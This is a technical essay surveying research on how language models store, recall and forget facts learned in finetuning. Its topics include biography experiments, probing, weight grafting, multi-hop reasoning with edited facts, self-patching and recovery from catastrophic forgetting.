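After some 540 passes through the single biographies, the model predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time when it had the preceding text. It answered 9.7% of the test questions. Most of these successes were birth dates, at 33%, and the birth date is the attribute that directly follows the name. A model with 682 million parameters and 1,350 passes did no better. Changing the biographies helped much more:

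| Biographies of each person | Correct answers to the test questions |
|---|---|
| one, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| one, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| five, differently worded, in the standard order | 41% |
| five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| five, differently worded and shuffled | 96.6% |

Every row used the same amount of training, so a model with five biographies per person saw each one only about a fifth as often. The gain therefore comes from variety. When Ovadia and colleagues added paraphrases of real news, they could not separate the effect of variety from that of the amount of text. Sentence order seems to matter more than wording, since reordering identical sentences helped more than rewording them in a fixed order.

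The second row shows that shuffling doesn't help if each person still has only one biography. But varied biographies of some people improve accuracy on others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 more people, whom they call celebrities, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one shuffled biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies, written by a Llama model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding Wikipedia and book text instead did not have this effect, and the gain was smaller when the celebrities' biographies had a different format from the others. The model apparently learns from the celebrities how to store facts from biographies of that kind, then applies this to people who appear in only one text.

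### Reading a fact from the name

Allen-Zhu and Li used two probes to see how the stored facts differed. The first applies a linear classifier to the last layer's output at six positions in a biography, each just before one of the attributes. The classifier tries to predict all six attributes from each position. The model's weights stay fixed, apart from a small trainable change to the token embeddings.

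In the model trained on one biography per person, the classifier predicted the employer with about 2% accuracy at the early positions and almost perfectly at the position directly before the employer's name. The low early accuracy is more informative than the later jump, which is expected because the model is about to output the name. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy was close to 100% for all six attributes at the first position, before the biography had mentioned any of them.

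Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the first model predicts an employer from all the preceding text, including the person's birthday and university, and does not link the employer to the name. To check this, they fixed the order within pairs of sentences, so that the university always came before the field of study, and varied everything else. The classifier then predicted the field of study considerably better once the university had appeared. Repeating the full name in every sentence, with the order unchanged and still one biography per person, raised accuracy for the birth city at the first position from 5.9% to 52.1%.

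The second probe takes as input only the person's name between a start marker and an end marker, and reads the last layer's output at the end marker. Its accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on the test questions. When the probe could not predict an attribute from the name alone, finetuning on questions rarely enabled the model to recall that attribute.

Allen-Zhu and Li's probes don't establish that the successful models use enrichment, although the paper describes these models as storing facts on the person's name. Attention at a later token reads the vectors that enter each layer at earlier tokens, so it can't copy what the final layer adds at the name. The second probe also reads a position after the name, where the model could have looked up the fact from the person's identity, much as the recall pathway would. The probes do show that the name is enough to retrieve the fact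 after varied training, but they don't show at which token of a longer prompt the retrieval happens.

Another limit is that the models were trained on no other text. A pretrained model has learned from many differently worded articles about the same people, so it may be more like the model trained with celebrities than the one trained without them, and a single wording might do less harm. Allen-Zhu and Li report that later work confirmed their results in a pretrained Llama with 7 billion parameters.

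### Statements and questions together

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, finetuned three pretrained models (Llama 3.2 3B, Pythia 2.8B and Qwen3 4B) on invented biographies of 10,000 people. Each person had one biography, with the attributes in a fixed order. In two-stage training, the model trains on all the biographies first and then on questions about half of the people. In mixed training, it trains on the same biographies and questions shuffled together. The test questions are again about the other half of the people.

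Llama could complete about 97% of the biographies after either kind of training, but its answers to the test questions differed widely. In a conference version of March 2026, which did not go through peer review, Zhang and colleagues give the accuracy for each attribute, listed here in the order of the biography:

| Training | Birth date | Birth city | University | Job | Employer | Blood type | Average |
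|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 78.9% | 47.8% | 21.7% | 19.1% | 16.4% | 31.3% | 35.9% |
| Mixed | 89.0% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 74.5% | 64.8% | 51.3% | 74.7% |

After two-stage training, accuracy is lower for facts that appear farther from the name, much as Saito and colleagues found for sentences in Wikipedia articles about films. Blood type is an exception, perhaps because it has only eight possible values and is easier to guess.

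Allen-Zhu and Li had already found that mixing questions with biographies helps when training a model from scratch. It brought accuracy to 86.6% with a single biography per person, though questions made up four fifths of the training text. Their model first learned facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies. They compare this to studying to pass the test.

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of mixing by comparing two vectors for each fact, one from just before the attribute in the biography and the other from the end of the question. Both come from layer 26 of Llama's 28 layers, before that layer's feedforward network has acted. For the job attribute, the two vectors agreed beyond a certain threshold for 76% of people after mixed training and 20% after two-stage training. These numbers are close to the accuracies in the table, 74.5% and 19.1%, partly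 because Zhang and colleagues compared only a part of each vector, which they chose so that the two vectors would differ most where recall fails.

A more informative test used shortened biographies. When the prompt was only "Meghan Charles was involved in work as", without the three earlier sentences, most of the difference between statement and question disappeared. The model trained in two stages had trouble with both the short statement and the question. It lacked the preceding text, and rewording the question as a statement could not replace that.

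Zhang and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict attributes from the last layer after four kinds of input. The classifiers were much more accurate when the input ended with the words for the relation, such as "was involved in work as". For the job attribute, the name and the relation words together gave 81.6% of the accuracy of the full biography after mixed training and 47.8% after two-stage training. Accuracy was poor with the name alone, which was enough in Allen-Zhu and Li's varied condition.

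This result fits better with the model retrieving the fact after it reads the relation words than with enrichment that places the finished fact at the name. Enrichment could still be happening, because Zhang and colleagues did not probe the middle layers at the name, from which later tokens would copy the fact. Their finetuning data also contained only one biography per person, and more versions of each biography might have strengthened the link to the name.

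### Parameters that statements and questions both change

The same study also looks for the stored facts in the weights. During training, the gradient for a parameter measures how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases, and each training step moves the parameter the opposite way to reduce the loss. Zhang and colleagues measure how strongly a task, either biographies or questions, influences parameter i by summing over the training examples n:

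$$\Delta_i^{\text{task}} = \sum_{n \in \text{task}} \eta_n\, g_i(n)$$

where η is the learning rate and g the gradient. They rank the parameters by this sum for each task, take the 100 million highest in each list, and call the parameters in both lists shared.

The test of whether shared parameters matter for recall uses the static grafting method of Panigrahi and colleagues. A first search finds the smallest set of finetuned parameters that restores 92–97% of the finetuned model's performance. The shared parameters are then reset to their pretrained values and held there while a second search finds the best set among the rest. The difference in accuracy between the two searches is the contribution of the shared parameters.

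After mixed training, the first search found 5.08 million parameters in Llama, of which about 470,000 (9.3%) were shared. The shared parameters accounted for 58.2 points of accuracy. After two-stage training, about 380,000 shared parameters accounted for 27.6 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that mixed training produces a larger and more effective set of shared parameters because the gradients from statements and questions point in similar directions.

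The shared parameters may be about equally important in both models once we allow for how often each model was right in the first place. If accuracy on the 1,000 people in this experiment was close to that in the table, these parameters contributed a little over three quarters of it in both models, and the mixed model would simply recall more. The ranking is also rough, because it rests on only 20 people and because the optimiser, AdamW, rescales each gradient before changing the weights, so the sum is not the actual change in a parameter.

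Even an exact version of this analysis, like any static graft, would identify weights but not the tokens at which they act. A shared parameter could help enrich the name's representation in both kinds of text or help retrieve the attribute just before the answer.

### Facts memorised through a meaningless token

Varied wording isn't always necessary for a model to recall a fact in ordinary English. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on invented facts, each written only as a subject, a meaningless token and an object, for example "Gene Finley", the token and "Cody Ross". There were 100 pairs for each of five relations, such as mother or author, and each relation had its own token. After 20 epochs, the model gave the right object for 36% of prompts in ordinary English.

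They then trained the model for one epoch on half of the pairs, using a single ordinary wording for each relation, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Accuracy on ten wordings absent from the training data rose to 76%, or 93% with two training wordings. For the author relation, one pair in one wording, repeated for eight epochs, was enough to reach 76%. Longer memorisation also helped. With 50 author pairs in the second phase, accuracy on new wordings rose from 35% after three epochs of memorising to 98% after twenty. Wu and colleagues found the general effect in eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

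This appears to contradict Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models memorised biographies almost perfectly but still could not answer questions after finetuning. The two experiments differ in size and in whether the models were pretrained, but I suspect the form of the text matters more. In a biography, the model can predict an employer from the university and the birth date. In Wu and colleagues' lines, the only cues are the subject and the meaningless token, so the model has to connect the object with them. If so, varied wording makes the other cues unreliable, and leaving them out of the text has the same effect. Repeating the full name in every sentence may work for a similar reason.

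However, the measure of accuracy is generous, because an answer counts as correct if the object appears anywhere in the next 50 tokens. After one epoch with a single wording, the average probability of the complete object for pairs left out of that epoch was 0.79 when the prompt used the training wording, but only 0.17 when the wording was new. A test of only the next token could therefore still show that recall depends on the phrase that ends the prompt.

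Wu and colleagues don't locate the facts by layer or matrix, but two of their results bear on the question. After memorisation, the model gave the object a probability near zero when prompted with the subject alone, and when they left out the meaningless token, the model did not generalise to ordinary wordings. The token seems to act as the cue that triggers retrieval. In the second phase, the average cosine similarity between the last-layer vectors for prompts ending in this token and those for new, ordinary wordings rose from 0.58 to 0.71, while similarity to unrelated prompts stayed at 0.50. We would expect this if the words for the relation took over the token's role near the end of the prompt. It would also be compatible with the object already being present at the subject's position, with attention retrieving it only when there is a cue.

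### A milder finetuning run

The training recipe can matter as well as the text. Nief and colleagues saw signs of catastrophic forgetting in their small models, meaning that training on the film sentences damaged what the models had learned before. They therefore repeated the experiment with gentler settings:

| Setting | Main run | Milder run |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
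| Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero | 0.01 | 0 |
| Added text | none | 10,000 examples from web pages and film reviews |
| Epochs | 10 | 10 |

In Nief and colleagues' results for Gemma, the overall pattern stayed the same, but using finetuned weights at only the actor's name or only the last token restored the answer less often. If using them at both positions remained about as effective as before, more of the facts must have needed both. The 53% that Gemma reached with finetuned weights at the last token is therefore partly due to heavy training on ten sentence patterns.

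Nief and colleagues made all three changes at once, so we can't tell which of them weakened the single positions. A learning rate ten times lower over the same number of epochs might leave each association weaker, so that a name reaches the top five only with contributions from both positions. The added text could have a different effect, which a study of narrowly finetuned models helps to explain.

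### Traces of a narrow subject

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines what finetuning on a single subject does to a model when the input has nothing to do with that subject. The experimenters ran each model before and after finetuning on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference between the vectors in the middle layer:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{n=1}^{10{,}000}\Big(h_j^{\text{ft}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{pre}}(x_n)\Big)$$

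Here h is the vector at token position j of sample x, and j covers the first five positions. If finetuning changed only how the model processes text about the finetuning subject, this average should contain little of interest. The experimenters tested this by finding which tokens the average makes more probable, and by adding a scaled copy of it to the finetuned model's vectors while the model answered unrelated requests.

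Of the 33 finetuned models, 20 had learned false facts from synthetic documents. These were made by finetuning four models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, separately on each of five sets of facts. In a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model finetuned on false facts about baking cakes, the average difference corresponded to words such as "Culinary". When the experimenters added this difference during a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a method for baking cakes. Across all 33 models, an automated investigator with access to these results identified the general subject of the finetuning more than twice as well as investigators that could only question the models.

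The paper attributes this constant shift to overfitting on texts that share one subject. Since every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by favouring cake-related text whatever the input. Removing the shift made the finetuned models worse at predicting their finetuning data and better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the shift, though the model sometimes learned the intended facts less well.

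Nief and colleagues' main run was narrow in the same way, because every sentence was about a film and its cast. Nobody has tested their models for such a shift, but it would affect how we interpret the grafts. The headline prompt begins with the actor's name, so finetuned weights there could add a general lean towards film casts along with anything specific to the actor. A shift that is the same for every input could make actors' names in general more probable than "a" or "her", and so bring a weakly retrieved co-star into the top five, but it can't supply the fact that Tom Cruise's co-star is Josh Hartnett. At the last token, it might help explain why the same unusual names recur in Gemma's outputs for different actors.

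The other text added in the milder run may have reduced this effect, in which case some of the lost accuracy had not come from recalling the right pair. The added text may instead have interfered with learning the pairs. Running the milder recipe with and without the extra 10,000 examples, on both the correct casts and a version with different pairings, would distinguish these two explanations.

### Predictions for natural text

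Nief and colleagues' templates put the two actors in one sentence or in a question and its answer, which trains the models to link the names in a form close to the test prompt. A film article provides much less training of this kind. As with the editor of *Oppenheimer*, the model may learn to predict a name only from the sentences before it. A prompt with only the film's title would then fail to produce the name, and using the finetuned weights at any choice of token positions would not show where the fact is stored.

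Rewriting the article should help most when the new versions change the order of the facts and repeat the full names. Rewording each sentence in place should help less, judging by the difference between 41% and 96.6% in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. Pretraining might also help, because a pretrained model has seen thousands of articles about older films in much the same format. These could help the model learn about new films, as the celebrity biographies helped with the invented ones. But Llama 2 had also seen such articles, and it still missed most of Jiang and colleagues' questions about films of 2023.

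For the facts that a model does recall, I would expect finetuned weights at any single position to be less effective than after training on templates. Weights at the last token would have had less training in producing a co-star after "with", since an article can introduce the actor in a cast list or plot description. It is harder to predict whether enrichment would weaken as much. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes suggest that varied text strengthens the fact's link to the name, which should favour enrichment if the link forms early enough in the network for later tokens to use it. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest a larger role for the words that express the relation, which would favour retrieval after those words.

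Accuracy with finetuned weights at both positions should hold up better, because this graft keeps whichever cues the model has learned to use at the name and at the end of the prompt. It could still fall if the model retrieves the fact at another word, such as the film's title. Articles also describe plots, production and reviews, so finetuning on them should raise the probability of actors' names in general less than finetuning on 10,000 sentences about casts. Fewer answers might then be correct by chance, which could lower the top-5 score on natural text and make the difference from the template score overstate how much real recall had weakened.

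## Using new facts in reasoning and losing old ones

The grafting experiments test whether a model can state a new fact. In practice, the model also has to combine that fact with others and should retain what it learned earlier. Both depend on where in the network recall happens.

### A question that needs two facts

Suppose a model learned in pretraining that Josh Hartnett was born in Minnesota, and in finetuning that Tom Cruise stars with him in *Difficult Pair*. To complete the prompt "Tom Cruise's co-star in *Difficult Pair* was born in the state of", the model has to get from Cruise and the film to Hartnett, and then from Hartnett to Minnesota. Hartnett is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but isn't named in the prompt.

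In a transformer, whatever a layer adds can affect only the layers above it, though attention can carry it to later tokens. Suppose the feedforward networks that link Hartnett to Minnesota are in layers 5 to 9 of an 18-layer model such as Gemma 2B. If enrichment has added "Hartnett" to the residual stream by layer 4, those networks can respond to it. If the model retrieves his name only in layer 15, at the last token, layers 5 to 9 have already run without it. The model could then name the co-star when asked but not say where he was born, unless layers 16 to 18 also hold his birthplace. Writing out the intermediate answer removes the problem, because "Josh Hartnett" then becomes part of the text and passes through every layer.

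The timing is reversed when the new fact is the second step, as in "The actor who played Maverick in *Top Gun* starred in a movie with". Cruise is the bridge entity here, and the model needs several layers to identify him. Finetuned weights in the low layers that respond to the words "Tom Cruise" aren't activated, because those words aren't in the prompt, but weights in the late layers can still recall the fact. So we should expect early enrichment to make a new fact usable as a first step, and late recall to make it usable as a second step.

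### Deeper retrieval in the second step

In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for this sequence in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, using facts from its pretraining. After each layer, they multiplied the vector at the last token by the unembedding matrix. On two-step prompts, the bridge entity was most readable in layers 15–17 and the answer in layers 21–24. When the prompt named the entity directly, there was no such peak before the answer.

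To test whether the model uses the bridge entity, the researchers altered the vector at the last token to give the entity's tokens the lowest possible scores while changing other scores as little as possible. Doing this in layers 17–19 made the right answer less probable. Suppressing an unrelated token did not, and suppressing the entity had little effect on one-step prompts.

A version of the experiment that altered only feedforward outputs had its effect in layers 17–21, so they conclude that deeper feedforward networks retrieve the second fact. I find this version less convincing because it measures the answer's probability from the same output it alters. Related words have similar unembedding vectors, so pushing down "Spain" could also push down "Madrid" even if the network retrieved nothing.

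Edited models provide stronger evidence. PMET, a successor to ROME, uses one-step prompts to edit feedforward networks in relatively low layers. After an edit that makes Hartford the capital of Spain, the model should name Hartford's mayor when asked for the mayor of Spain's capital. It should also answer "Hartford" when asked for the capital of the country where Barcelona is. Accuracy was 64.3% when the edited fact was needed in the first step, as in the mayor question. When it was needed in the second step, as in the Barcelona question, accuracy was 2.9%, and models typically gave the old answer.

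Zhang, Li and colleagues then added a second edit in deeper layers, using two-step prompts. On part of their test set, this raised two-step accuracy from 15.9% to 28.4%. Two-step prompts on the lower layers gave 15.1%, and one-step prompts on the deeper layers gave 17.7%. Because the same two-step prompts helped at one depth and not at the other, this result is better evidence of location than a successful edit alone, which Wang and Veitch showed to be poor evidence. However, the two-step prompts came from the same collection of facts as the test questions, so some of the gain may reflect practice on similar questions.

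Finetuning can change every layer, not just the layers an editing method targets, so it might store a new fact at several depths, but it doesn't seem to do so reliably. In the same paper, basic finetuning on the edited facts gave 1.9% accuracy on questions with two to four steps, even when the model could write out its reasoning.

### Combining new facts with old ones

The difficulty is greatest when both facts are new. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models that had learned invented facts by finetuning failed completely to combine two of them without written reasoning. They had some success when each training document contained both facts, or when both facts were in the prompt. The prompt case is easier because the model can attend to the facts directly instead of retrieving them from its weights. Training on both facts in one document may teach the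 model a direct association between the first entity and the final answer, which would let it skip the entity that links the two facts.

Written reasoning helps only if the model recalls the new fact while it reasons. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a reasoning model that had learned the name of a new mayor of New York City from many paraphrased questions. When asked directly, the model gave the name but called the answer hypothetical or fictional. It didn't use the fact when asked for the mayor of the place where the publisher Grove Press has its headquarters.

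Models do better when only one of the facts is new. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025), a model finetuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" correctly answers that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. Feng and colleagues explain this with three kinds of component. Informative components store the new fact as changes in their weights. Upstream components query the informative components by delivering a representation of John Doe that the changed weights respond to. Downstream components process the output, here by turning Tokyo into Japanese. The model learns the upstream and downstream components, which together form the extractive structure, during pretraining.

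They propose that a model acquires these structures when its pretraining text contains implications of facts it has already learned. If so, the order of the text should matter, because a model trained on the implication before the fact has nothing to extract. Grafting the weight changes that make up an extractive structure onto a model with counterfactual facts should also let that model derive the counterfactual implications. They report both effects. Their graft transfers a way of using facts, whereas Nief and colleagues use grafts to find the token positions at which a model retrieves facts.

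Feng and colleagues also find that models can learn facts in both early and late layers, and that the layer affects how the facts generalize, as the timing argument predicts. Downstream components can use a fact recalled in an early layer, while recall in a late layer gives upstream components time to identify the person in question.

Models can also recall older facts that are of little use to them for inference. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) calls such facts inert, and calls facts active if they support generalization beyond their own recall. One of its tests is whether a model that learned to pair Paris with "crab" also pairs Munich with "crab". Whether a fact was linearly readable before finetuning predicted this kind of generalization better than whether the model could recall it.

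### Moving a vector to another layer

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) study the case with two new facts inside the network. They call the difference between recalling a fact and reasoning with it the Knowing–Using Gap. Their facts come from a biomedical and an academic knowledge base. Before finetuning, the six models they tested could answer only 4–6% of the direct questions.

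In a chaining question, the model has to use one fact to find the next. For example, it is trained on which gene or protein is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3) and which drug targets IGFBP3 (Mecasermin), then tested on which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo. In an intersection question, the model has to find what two entities share, such as the protein that carries two given drugs. This is easier, because the answer to either training question is also the answer to the test question.

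When Dai and colleagues taught the models 1,000 facts at once, the models recalled at least 97% of them but answered only 5–18% of the chaining questions, compared with 77–98% of the intersection questions. Larger models did little better at chaining. They also trained models on only the facts behind a single question. All the models memorised these facts, and 30–61% of the models could answer the chaining question at the end of training. With LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices in place of the full weights, the models took an average of about 10 epochs to memorise the facts and about 16 to answer the chaining question. The delay is approximate because the second average leaves out the many runs that never succeeded.

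To find out whether a failing model has the information it needs, they use self-patching, a form of activation patching in which both vectors come from the same finetuned model:

1. Run the test question and save the vectors at the tokens of the first entity, here "embryo", after a source layer s.
2. Run the question again and, after a target layer t, overwrite the vectors at those tokens with the saved ones.
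3. Let the layers above t finish the computation, and check the answer.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

In symbols, with T for the entity's tokens, the patch is

$$\tilde{h}^{(t)}_T \leftarrow h^{(s)}_T$$

If s is above t, the layers in between process the vector a second time. If s is below t, the vector skips them. If the two are equal, nothing changes. Self-patching can be used on questions that the model gets wrong, unlike causal tracing, which needs a run in which the model answers correctly.

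The results below are for chaining questions from the biomedical data, after training on 1,000 facts. In the last column, a question counts as correct if any pair of layers produced the right answer.

| Model | No patch | Written reasoning | Vector from an unrelated question | Own vector, any pair of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
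| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

Dai and colleagues present the last column as an upper bound, and it is a generous one. Qwen2.5 3B has 36 layers, so there are 1,296 pairs of layers, and each pair is a chance to produce the right answer. They wrote the unrelated vector only into the layer it came from, which gives 36 chances and makes it a weaker control than it looks. Some of the difference between the two columns must come from the larger number of chances.

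Other results are harder to explain by repeated attempts. Among the single-question runs that eventually succeeded, at least one patch fully restored the answer at the moment of memorisation in 73% of the Llama runs and 63% of the Qwen runs. Without a patch, the models answered correctly at that point in only 12% and 5% of those runs, respectively. The patch also worked best at the entity's own tokens. Among Qwen2.5 7B runs that had memorised the facts but never answered the chaining question, patching there scored 0.64, compared with 0.40 at the end marker and 0.14 at a random position.

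The most effective patches copied vectors from early or late layers into the middle layers. Patching vectors into layers near the output never helped. Dai and colleagues infer that finetuning stores new facts in early or very late layers, where direct recall can use them but the middle layers that do the reasoning cannot. They add that once the model has memorised the facts, the training loss is too small to move them to other layers.

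The late vectors fit the timing argument. At "embryo", the model may produce IGFBP3 only in a high layer, and moving the vector down lets the middle layers process it again with the bridge entity now present. But moving it down also gives the model extra computation on the same vector, so the gain doesn't show that the fact was stored in the high layer. The early vectors need a different explanation, because they skip layers. Self-patching can't show whether a vector from a low layer contains the new fact or little more than the entity's name in a form to which the middle layers respond better.

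### Training the layers to agree

If the information is present but in the wrong layer, training might move it. The remedy that Dai and colleagues propose, layer-wise representation self-distillation, adds a term to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}\frac{\big\lVert h_i^{\text{mid}} - h_i^{\text{late}}\big\rVert^2}{\big\lVert h_i^{\text{late}}\big\rVert^2}$$

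The new loss term moves the entity's vector at half the model's depth closer to its vector at three quarters of the depth, which training treats as a fixed target. The training data contain only the single-fact questions, and the finished model runs without any patch.

| Model | Chaining accuracy, plain finetuning | With the added term (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
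| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

Accuracy improved in all 12 comparisons (three random seeds for each of the four models), and direct recall stayed at 98% or higher. Applying the term to the tokens just before the entity didn't improve accuracy, and aligning two late layers improved it only a little, so both position and depth matter. Even the best model still fails on more than four fifths of the questions.

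In pilot runs with Qwen2.5 3B, the direction of the pull between layers 11 and 18 made little difference. Pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 gave 15.3%, and pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 gave 15.9%, compared with 10.2% for plain finetuning. The remedy may therefore work partly by making the layers more alike, so that a component can use a vector from either depth, and not only by bringing information from late layers to earlier ones. However, pulling layer 18 towards layer 9 ruined direct recall.

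### Early and late layers, and the two pathways

The early and late storage that Dai and colleagues describe does not correspond directly to the enrichment and recall pathways that Nief and colleagues found, because "early" and "late" refer to layers, while the pathways are defined by token positions. Nearly all the self-patching experiments change only the vectors at the first entity. Information in a vector there counts as enrichment, even in a late layer.

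Such late enrichment would be enough to answer a direct question, because an attention head in a higher layer could copy the name to the last token, where it needs no further processing. In a chaining question, the model has to use the name to recall another fact, but the name would arrive above the layers that could have used it. This would explain how a model can pass a grafting test at the actor's name and still fail to reason with the co-star.

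The recall pathway fits less well. If the model retrieves a fact only at the last token, the fact need not be present at the entity in any layer. Moving the entity's vector could then help only indirectly, by giving later components a clearer cue. The score of 0.40 for patches at the end marker shows that useful information is also available at the end of the question, but not which weights put it there.

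Weight grafting on two-step questions would distinguish these cases. Facts that Gemma recalls with finetuned weights at the last token alone should work poorly as first steps if they depend on late recall, so Gemma should rarely give the correct birthplace of a co-star recalled this way. Facts that it recalls with finetuned weights at the actor's name alone should work better, provided the enrichment happens in low enough layers. The experimenter would first have to check that the model has learned the birthplace and that finetuning hasn't made it harder to recall.

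### Old facts that disappear and return

Finetuning can do this, as the hallucinations in Dang and colleagues' experiments showed. Such losses are usually called catastrophic forgetting, but we can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model has lost the fact or only access to it. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built a setting where we can see the difference.

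One experiment used two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The possible answers for each attribute were split at random into two halves, the first for people in A and the second for people in B. A small transformer learned all of these facts and was then finetuned on 500 new people, with none of the old facts repeated.

If the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly. If the answers came only from B's half, recall of B barely changed at first, but recall of A fell to 12% before the model had learned most of the new facts. As training continued, recall of A partly returned, then slowly declined again. The model never saw A during finetuning, so the facts it recovered must have been in its weights all along. Even at the lowest point, the correct answer ranked first among the answers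 in A's half for 86% of these facts, but answers from B's half ranked above it.

A much simpler model reproduces the whole sequence. It represents each fact by a key

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where μ is common to all facts, e is specific to one, and α sets how much the keys share. In a transformer, the shared part corresponds to the wording that all questions about birthplaces have in common. One matrix turns the key into an internal vector h, a normalisation step rescales h to a fixed length, and a second matrix turns the result into scores for the answers. Early in finetuning, the vector of every old fact a moves in nearly the same way:

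$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

Here δ̄ is the average error on the new facts, expressed as a gradient with respect to their vectors. While the new answers all come from one half, correcting each error makes that half more probable, and because the keys overlap, the correction also shifts the vectors of the old facts. The old vectors keep much the same arrangement relative to one another, but the shift makes the wrong half of the answers more probable for them.

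Normalisation brings the facts back. Let s be the size of the shift and σ the size of the part of each vector that is specific to its fact. In a vector of dimension d,

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\gamma_{\text{shared}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{own}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

The two γ terms measure how far the shared and the specific parts favour the right answers to the new facts over the model's current predictions. At first the specific parts favour wrong answers, so γ_own is negative and the shift grows. Because the vector's length is fixed, a larger shift weakens the specific parts. Once the model has learned the new facts, γ_own becomes positive. The shift is then weakening parts that favour the right answers, so training reduces it. Without normalisation, the old facts never returned. The later decline instead comes from small changes specific to each fact,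 which accumulate and are never reversed.

The transformer's behavior matches this account. Subtracting the average change in the scores of the old facts removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. Palit and colleagues also restored groups of weights to their values before finetuning to see which ones caused the shift. The attention value and output matrices accounted for 84% of it, and the query and key matrices for 11%. This transformer had no feedforward networks. In one that did, the shift was divided almost equally between those networks and the value and output matrices. The collapse was also shallower, with recall of A falling to 53% and recovering to 93%.

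### Recovery in a pretrained model

Real facts don't divide neatly into two halves, so Palit and colleagues repeated the test with OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. They tracked 422 facts from CounterFact, chosen from a larger set the model had answered correctly. Under this test's stricter scoring, it started at 87% accuracy on the tracked facts. They finetuned the model on new facts, either about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages, or about real products and their manufacturers. No new answer began with the same token as an answer to a tracked fact.

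Recall of the old facts rose to about 93% over the first 25 to 30 steps. For every fact it gained in this period, the model had already ranked the right answer first among the possible answers but had given a higher probability to some other continuation. Finetuning had taught it to produce an answer instead. Finetuned weights at the last token may move a co-star's name into the top five in the same way.

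Recall then fell. The table shows recall near the low point and later in training, along with the result of removing one direction from the change in each weight matrix.

| New facts | Training step | Old facts recalled | Old facts recalled with one direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% |

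The removed direction is the top singular component of the change, the single pattern of inputs and outputs that accounts for more of the change than any other, though typically only about 15% of its squared size. Removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. The edit also reduces recall of new facts, with accuracy at step 400 falling from 90% to 40% for the invented people and from 100% to 66% for the products. Its effect differs from that of undoing some of the training. For the products, the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts and 66% of the new ones, while the unedited model had recalled 72% of the old facts when it reached 66% on the new ones.

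Only training on the invented people brought old facts back by itself. Palit and colleagues suggest that this is because an invented person's name gives no clue to the employer, so the shared direction soon stops improving the predictions. It keeps improving them for cars, whose names suggest a carmaker, so training does not push the model to reduce it. They acknowledge that the two sets of facts differ in other ways and that they tested only one pretrained model.

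The film facts in Nief and colleagues' experiments resemble the invented people, because the casts are random and the answers are all actors' names. By this account, any shared shift towards those names should have shrunk by the end of training. Real films are more like the products, because a film's country, genre and period give some indication of its cast. Finetuning on real articles might therefore keep older film facts hidden for longer, even if the more varied text makes the shift smaller at first. Removing the top direction from the finetuned weights before grafting them would show how much of the score at the last token depends on that direction.

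### A memory with known addresses

A model may also be unable to access a fact even when we know exactly where it is stored. Gao, Tian and colleagues (*Writability and the Pathway*, 2026) added two memory tables to GPT-2 and left the original weights unchanged. At each position, the last two or three tokens determine which rows of a table the model reads, so they could list every row that a training sentence uses. They trained these rows on 50 invented facts, one sentence each, such as "Altherion was founded in the year 1380".

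The model completed all 50 sentences correctly, but none of its answers to ordinary questions about the same facts exactly matched the expected one. Exact matching is too strict, because it rejects a correct answer given in a full sentence. The right word or number appeared somewhere in 5.3% of the answers. Also training the matrices that read the tables raised this to 28.7%. However, when asked about things that were not in the training data, the same models gave the answer to a different trained fact 31.3% of the time, so many of the apparent successes may be unrelated to the entity in the question.

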